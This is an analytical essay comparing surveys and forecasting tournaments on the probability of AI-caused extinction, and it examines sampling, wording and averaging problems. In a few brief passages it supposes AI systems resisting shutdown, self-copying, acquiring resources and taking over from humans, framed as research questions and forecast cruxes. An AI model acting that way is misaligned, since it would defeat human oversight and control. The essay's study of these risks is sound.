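The overall figure of 18% gives extra weight to people from the Oxford conferences, who were a fifth of those invited but supplied two fifths of the answers. Weighting each group by the number invited would lower the mean to about 12%. Neither figure describes "AI experts" in general, because Müller and Bostrom chose the mix of groups.

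They describe the gap as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, which doesn't quite fit, since they also write that the vast majority of people at the Oxford conferences did technical work. Those people stood out for their commitment to building general AI and their high expectations of it. Their median probability that machines would greatly surpass people within thirty years of matching them was 90%, compared with 50% among the most cited authors. Anyone who expects machines that powerful has more reason to think they could be disastrous.

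Some people refused to take part because of their opinions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer, and three did. Müller and Bostrom compared when these three and the other respondents expected human-level machines. They found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle that, and the comparison did not cover the question about catastrophe.

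### People who work on the risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders think advanced AI would probably kill everyone, sent two questions to about 117 people who work on long-term risks from AI. The recipients were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, a funder and two university centres, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. He also asked how likely the same loss was as a result of too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%.

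Neither figure is a probability of extinction. One respondent pointed out that the wording could cover a future far better than the present but not as good as it might have been. The results also depended heavily on one employer, MIRI, whose staff who replied gave a mean of 80% on the first question, compared with 28% among people who named any other employer. Only 27 people named an employer, and five of them worked at MIRI.

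At about the same time, another team surveyed many of the same organisations and some others, and got 75 replies. The median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, compared with 30% in Bensinger's survey, and the mean was 23%. Unlike Bensinger's, this question included deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made the answers higher, if anything. But only one of the 43 people who named an employer was from MIRI. Respondents also chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal.

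Insiders can misjudge their colleagues' views. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. On the closest question in his survey, 11 of 19 (58%) gave a probability above 10%.

In February 2026, the organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Their answers ranged from 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey, to 95%.

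The question did not mention AI, so anyone who quotes the 25% as "AI safety leaders' p(doom)" is adding that cause themselves. Most attendees presumably had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from the wider effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment was the larger danger.

The same people gave 2033 as their median date for a 50% chance of AGI, which the organisers defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 put the automation of every occupation in 2116. Automating every occupation is a higher bar, and the AI Impacts answers are more than two years older, but those differences don't easily explain a gap of 83 years.

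When the organisers published the results, a researcher in the field objected that they had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by central figures in that circle to read, and then polled them. One organiser agreed that the guests had a common outlook, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but thought that many had answered before reading the essays. The guests' common outlook is enough to rule out treating the 25% as the view of AI experts at large.

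### The audience at a Harvard lecture

The highest median comes from the least expert group, the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, out of about 180 present, who filled in a survey both before and after. Eight of the 89 were academics, and about two thirds were retired or worked outside universities.

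Kestin and Soares used AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment but told people to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The answers are therefore conditional probabilities, and someone who expects governments to step in could give a high answer here and a low one to the original question. People chose from seven bands, and before the talk the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band.

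Afterwards the mean was six points higher, up from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The median moved into the next band, 60% to 80%, which makes the change look larger than it was because each band is 20 points wide.

The audience was unusually concerned about AI risk even before Soares spoke. Kestin and Soares also asked people waiting for the talk whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using wording from earlier polls. In the audience, 93% agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The surveys took place in different years, but the gap between the students and the audience at the same university is mostly due to who chooses to attend a talk about AI catastrophe.

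| Respondents | Answers | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom | not stated | superintelligent AI kills everyone before 2100 | 5% |
| AI conference and journal authors, 2023, AI Impacts | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| Staff of AI risk organisations, 2021, second survey | 75 | existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
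| Staff of AI risk organisations, 2021, Bensinger | 44 | future drastically worse because AI does not do what its deployers wanted | 30% |
| Lecture audience before the talk, 2026, Kestin and Soares | 89 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment, if companies proceed unimpeded | 40–60% |

### Worried people enter the field, and unworried people don't study it

People who work on AI risk can have a high average estimate simply because worried researchers are more likely to choose that work, even if they know nothing that other researchers don't. Imagine a field of 1,000 AI researchers in which 100 put the risk of extinction at 30% and 900 put it at 2%. The average is 4.8%. If one in five of the worried researchers and one in a hundred of the others move into safety work without changing their estimates, the new safety field has 29 members, 20 of them worried, and their average is about 21%.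 A survey of safety researchers would then give an average about four times as high as a survey of the whole field.

Selection also works in the other direction. People who think the danger is imaginary rarely spend years studying it, so most people who know the arguments well found them convincing. Dreyfus thought even writing such a questionnaire was a waste of time. Critics like him may have good objections that they never work out in detail because they have moved on to other work. The same effect applies to timelines, since a researcher who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to build a career on its dangers now.

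Ordinary AI researchers are also a selected group. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could lower researchers' estimates, since someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone might not want to help build it. Answering a survey is also a choice, and Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American that people "keen to have their voices heard" are more likely to do so.

One explanation is that safety researchers worry more because they know more. Severin Field makes a version of this case in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on a Cambridge fellowship that Field also attended. Of these, 111 (about 10%) answered. Despite the paper's title, the published results contain no probabilities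 of doom. Field asked how well people knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The term was unfamiliar or known only by name to 63%, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, which understates how many recognised the term.) For scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% knew at most the name.

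People who knew these terms tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about the risk may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may come from the Cambridge fellows, whom Field had recruited as a group and who knew the terms and were worried. Field's occupation percentages match whole numbers of people only if 86 answered that question, in which case about eight were safety researchers. The correlation also can't show whether learning the terms made people worried or worry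 led them to learn the terms.

Field also ran a small experiment that bears on this more directly. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. The warnings made no clear difference to what people believed. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes of reading can't replace years in the field. But if ignorance were the main reason AI researchers aren't more worried, one would expect a good summary of the arguments to worry them somewhat more than these texts did.

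Newcomers in the Harvard audience did respond to the arguments. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability after the talk and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who rated themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, however, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew little. If knowledge were the source of the worry, one would expect those who knew more to give higher estimates.

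Selection therefore probably explains more of the gap between AI researchers and safety researchers than knowledge does, though the data behind this judgement are weak. A better test would follow many students from before they first encountered the arguments, and check whether those who studied them longest had changed their minds or had been worried from the start.

### What 4,260 researchers said when nobody mentioned extinction

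The largest survey of AI researchers seems to contradict all of these figures. A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them most about AI, without suggesting answers, and about 3% named existential risk. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not".

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the UCL team collected the names of 165,226 authors from AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. Of those, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, but only 4,260 of the people who finished had also ticked the consent box, so the usable answers come from about 4% of the people invited. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Both rates are well below AI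 Impacts' 15%, perhaps because UCL offered no payment, and the larger sample doesn't make up for the low response rate.

The team collected the answers in June and July 2024 but did not publish any results until 2025, in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices*. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* noted that the survey was done before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering.

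The 3% comes from 3,718 written replies to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning each reply to as many as three. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, appearing in 3.4% of replies, or roughly 126. The most common worry, malicious use, appeared in only 10.6%, so no single worry was typical.

The share of people who had something like extinction in mind depends on which categories are counted. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories, although AI Impacts would have counted permanent disempowerment together with extinction. Adding both gives 8.4%, or less if some replies fell into more than one category. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

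Even 8% is far below the 41% to 51% of AI Impacts' respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. But an open question about worries measures something different from a request for a probability. Suppose every researcher thought there was a 5% chance of extinction from AI and a 90% chance that AI would flood the internet with lies. Asked for their greatest worry, they might all say lies, because lies are nearly certain and already here. A survey with the open question would then accurately report that nobody named extinction, while a survey asking for its probability would accurately report a median of 5%.

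UCL's own data show how large this effect can be. When the team let people tick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% chose misinformation, according to Tech Brew, but only 8.8% wrote about it when asked to name one worry unprompted. The 3.4% is therefore as weak a sign that AI researchers are unconcerned about extinction as the 8.8% is that they are unconcerned about misinformation.

Asking for a probability has the opposite fault, because it makes people give a number even if, like some of AI Impacts' respondents, they have barely thought about the subject. The open question better shows what researchers think about on their own and would like governments to work on, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

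O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how much they disagree. Researchers are unproven as forecasters, but headlines hide the disagreement more than the surveys do, since AI Impacts published the full spread of answers.

Respondents' main worries also varied with their beliefs about AGI. Just over half of UCL's respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were five times as likely as those who agreed to name hype.

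Only 9% of respondents to UCL's survey thought that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, while 54% thought the benefits were greater and 33% saw a balance. That 9% is surprisingly low if nearly half of AI researchers really believe there is a 10% chance that AI will end or permanently ruin human life. The two samples may differ. Some people may also expect benefits so large that they would accept the risk. There is some support for this in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and two co-authors, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, where 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. Or the probabilities people give in questionnaires may have little connection with how they otherwise judge the technology.

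## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: 169 participants

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. FRI's members include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters. Researchers who spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire may give numbers with little thought, so FRI tried to get better-considered ones by giving participants several months, opponents to argue with and money for doing well. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Both figures are often quoted.

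Other researchers have also relied on the tournament's forecasts for risks besides AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which examines whether faster science is worth the added danger, treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe but warns that they could be wrong.

### Four rounds, and a way to score forecasts for 2100

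The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Hadshar, who described the AI results in a post written with FRI, gives these two numbers the wrong way round. The group worked through 59 questions, many of which asked about several dates, in four rounds:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. FRI put superforecasters in online teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with other experts. They compared reasons and could change their forecasts.
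3. FRI merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the mixed teams argued and forecast again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise its own.

Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

For dates up to 2030, FRI could reward people by comparing their forecasts with events. That doesn't work for forecasts about 2100, and it would never work for extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For the later dates, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. Those who predicted these answers most accurately scored highest.

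Suppose the superforecasters' answer is 0.4% and the experts' is 3%. Someone who believes 20% but predicted 0.5% and 3% for the two groups scores well, while someone who believes 0.4% but predicted 2% and 10% scores badly. The score measures how well people predict others' opinions, so if all the participants made the same mistake, those who best predicted it would score highest. FRI hopes that people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at judging the risk itself. Hadshar cites some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

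FRI also gave prizes for persuasive explanations, so participants had a reason to try to change one another's minds.

### Who the experts were

FRI recruited experts by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts judged applicants' expertise from their publications and careers, a third person settled disagreements, and FRI offered places to the most expert applicants. Because people volunteered, there is no response rate, and nobody knows how their opinions compared with those of experts who did not volunteer.

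Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI. The others were 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. Twenty-nine of the AI specialists answered the question about extinction from AI, and the claim that "AI experts" see a 3% chance of extinction is based on their answers. Thirty answered the question about catastrophe.

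Accounts of the tournament sometimes use "expert" for people who are not AI specialists. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* groups all kinds of experts together because few AI specialists had answered its questions, which were on topics such as AI spending. About a third of these experts were neither AI specialists nor generalists on existential risk.

About 42% of the experts (roughly 34 people) said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters (roughly 8 people). Going to a meetup doesn't commit anyone to a view about AI, but the movement probably supplied more worried experts than a random draw would have. Shared social circles also make answers less independent. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters, so many of the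 experts were judging the importance of their own work.

Experts also dropped out much more often than superforecasters, at 51% compared with 19%, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. If those rates apply to all 169 participants, about 41 experts and 17 superforecasters left, and 111 people finished. The AI figures have answers from 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so the published medians include some opinions that people gave partway through the tournament before dropping out.

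The same reader suspected that dropout reflected a deeper difference between superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters already forecast in their spare time, so joining was a natural choice for them, while an expert had to be unusually open to odd ideas to sign up for months of argument about existential risk. Such experts might also be more willing to believe in extinction by AI. Personality tests could have checked this, but the reader had no test results.

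### The medians for extinction and catastrophe

The tournament's extinction question counted any outcome in which AI reduces the world's population below 5,000, which is slightly broader than the death of every human. The catastrophe question covered AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Event caused by AI | Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
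|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times as high. Their median for extinction by 2030 is 200 times as high, although both groups thought that outcome extremely unlikely.

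The AI experts' 3% is lower than the 5% from AI Impacts' surveys, even though FRI drew many of its experts from circles that worry about AI. But FRI counted only the death of nearly all humans by 2100, whereas AI Impacts asked a broader question with no deadline.

FRI also asked about extinction from any cause by 2100. The median estimate was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Quoting the 6% as the experts' estimate for extinction from AI doubles the real figure. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

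Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as one caused by AI (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). They evidently thought that nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity but would almost always leave survivors, and that an AI catastrophe would be more likely to kill everyone.

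Superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk but still supported putting resources into reducing it. When FRI asked participants how they would spend an extra $10,000 on avoiding existential risks, or assign 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything yet, superforecasters gave nuclear risk the most and AI the second most. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI neglected rather than the greatest danger.

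People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the best-scoring fifth, 16 superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100 and five AI experts had a median of 0.24%. Someone who trusted the scoring method would therefore put the risk below even the superforecasters' 0.38%. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting superforecasters, and the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may simply know their friends' opinions. A median of five experts is also weak evidence.

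### Answers that differ by a factor of 100 billion

FRI published the individual answers, which vary enormously. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave a chance below one in five million. Most of the AI experts gave a chance between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. For extinction by 2030, the experts' answers spanned a factor of roughly ten billion.

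With a spread like this, the published figure depends largely on the choice of average. If five hypothetical forecasters answered 0.0000001% (one in a billion), 0.001%, 0.4%, 2% and 10%, their median would be 0.4% and their mean about 2.5%. Some analysts prefer the geometric mean for numbers of such different sizes. For five answers, it is the fifth root of their product, which here is about 0.015%. The mean is more than 160 times the geometric mean.

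If the first forecaster answers 0.3% instead of one in a billion, the median stays at 0.4% and the mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean rises twentyfold, to 0.3%. A reader who sees only the median can't tell whether the lower half of the group thinks extinction is unlikely or practically impossible. It is also unclear whether people have a real sense of the difference between one in a million and one in a billion. The mean avoids that problem because tiny answers barely affect it, but it depends almost entirely on the few most worried people.

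Confidence intervals don't measure this disagreement. A reader of FRI's announcement was surprised that the 95% intervals for total extinction risk were so narrow, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. Those intervals show where the median answer would probably fall if FRI repeated the exercise with similar people. If most answers near the middle are close together, the interval will be narrow however far apart the other answers are.

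### Four months of argument changed few minds

FRI wanted to learn whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side "materially moved" the other, despite financial incentives. Two perfectly rational people who respect each other's judgement and share all their evidence should end up much closer together than these groups did.

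Karger and colleagues think that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when the outcome won't embarrass anyone. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The second finding is stronger evidence, because moderate forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100 could also be the consistent view of someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable. It is also unclear why only the worried side would be prone to confirmation bias, since a sceptic who says 0.0001% about 2100 is equally safe from embarrassment.

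In the discussion of FRI's announcement, several participants gave more ordinary explanations for the lack of agreement. One had been on a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, remembered waiting more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten the question by the time it came. Many notes looked hastily written, and a single forecast about pandemics had taken this participant about 90 minutes. Another had wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were adequate for such a complicated subject. Under those conditions, the lack of agreement is only weak evidence that the two sides were closed to argument.

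### From 5% to one in 15 million by changing the format

Alongside the tournament, FRI surveyed the educated public, partly to test how much the format of a question affects the answers. When the survey asked for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, the median answer was 5%. When it instead gave examples of very rare events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

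The likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers a question brings to mind. Percentages make people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99. Odds such as "1 in a million" are familiar from lotteries and lightning strikes. FRI changed both the format and the examples, so the result can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that the lower answer is better, because a list of very rare events is an anchor too.

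The experiment makes any single figure for the public's estimate close to meaningless, but experts may not be as easy to sway. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. The "1 in X" format could, for example, lower superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand instead of a million.

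The tournament's answers partly support the FRI employee. Superforecasters answered in percentages and still had a median of 0.0001% for 2030, and the AI experts' median was 0.02%, so the format evidently did not stop them from giving very small numbers. Their answers for 2100 are less reassuring, because 3% is the sort of number people tend to give when asked for a percentage. The experiment is probably a greater worry for surveys like AI Impacts', in which many respondents, like the public, had barely thought about the subject. Nobody in that exchange had a test of the two formats on experts to settle the matter.

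### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

After FRI published the tournament's results, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was not enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote that he had been unprepared to meet intelligent people who considered AI overhyped. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes both in describing a follow-up that FRI ran in April and May 2023. The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree.

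FRI chose 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. It then looked for 11 people likely to put the chance above 10%, and found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. They were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject.

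The project lasted eight weeks. Participants argued on a forum and had fortnightly video calls with someone from the other side, in which each summarised the other's position. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a functioning economy would not count.

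| Group | When | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose, but their mean fell. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the public and political reaction to AI that spring, including the prospect of regulation, as their reason. That reaction had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

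FRI chose participants because their estimates were below 1% or above 10%, which guaranteed a wide gap between the two groups from the start. The final 0.12% and 20% therefore don't show what superforecasters and experts in general believe. The project does help explain why the gap persisted after so much discussion.

Both groups could summarise their opponents' arguments well, and the sceptics had put in the equivalent of two working weeks, so ignorance of the other side's case was not the main reason. Alexander's explanation therefore looks doubtful, at least for these 11 sceptics.

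Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

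Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system.

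This last point was not decisive. FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which allows for many survivors in remote places. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

The groups' forecasts were closer over a much longer period. FRI asked for the chance that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable on average. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. It would be misleading to say the sceptics think AI is safe. Several objected to the label, and one said that a 1% risk was high.

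Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about what this implies. One thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record is evidence against the prediction. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. The first reader explains why worried people argue as they do, but that doesn't make their arguments more reliable. The second reader's point depends on how well a good record on ordinary questions predicts accuracy on this one, and the tournament has since produced some evidence about that.

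### What had come true by mid-2025

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each one separately. It published the results in September 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved. Domain experts are experts answering questions in their own field.

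| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did. The experts' median date for it was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. This is evidence that the experts better understood the direction of AI, but it is weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because the rapid improvement of large language models drove all four results. Anyone who expected that improvement would have done well on all four.

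The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology.

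The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than the educated public. But on average, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. Such rules do well when most questions are about slow changes or rare events that didn't happen.

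The tournament's designers wanted to know whether the participants who were most accurate in the short run were more or less worried about extinction. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so a policymaker cannot use these results to decide between 0.38% and 3%. The test was also limited, since it covered 38 questions on several subjects over only three years. In one earlier competition that compared superforecasters with other people, the average question was open for 214 days. A forecast from 2022 to 2100 covers a period more than a hundred times as long.

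The errors about AI give some reason to think that the superforecasters' extinction figure was too low, and a survey that FRI held after the tournament suggests by how much. The 78 superforecasters who answered it gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, they raised it to 1%, while the AI experts who answered, just over 20 of them, went from 2% to 6%. FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that could replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. These answers suggest that superforecasters who became convinced AGI was coming would raise their estimate about fourfold, but still give a much lower figure than the experts. They might raise it further if they expected AGI well before 2070, since that would leave more time for something to go wrong before 2100.

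More of the tournament's questions are due to be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of this at 1% and the experts put it at 9%. FRI has since set up a standing panel of experts, whose forecasts are three to four years newer than the tournament's.

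## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: forecasts from 2025 and 2026

FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. FRI surveys the same people about once a month and plans to do so for at least three years. In mid-2026 the panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Each estimate applies only if AI progresses at the stated speed, though a headline could easily present either one as "the risk".

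### Who joined and who didn't

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy organisations and think tanks. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had taken part in earlier FRI projects.

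FRI wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It listed highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, researchers at institutions prominent in AI policy, and people who had written top-rated conference papers, helped build leading models, or worked at well-funded AI companies. It also invited people from TIME's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and 12 of them joined. It later expanded its lists to get enough participants.

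| Field in which FRI found them | People on the full lists | Completed a survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

About 93% of the people on the lists gave no forecasts because they refused, ignored the invitation, or signed up but never finished a survey. The other 59 experts on the panel presumably came mostly from 172 people whom earlier invitees had recommended. If so, about a third of those recommended took part, compared with about 7% of the people on the lists. Referrals also tend to bring in people who know one another.

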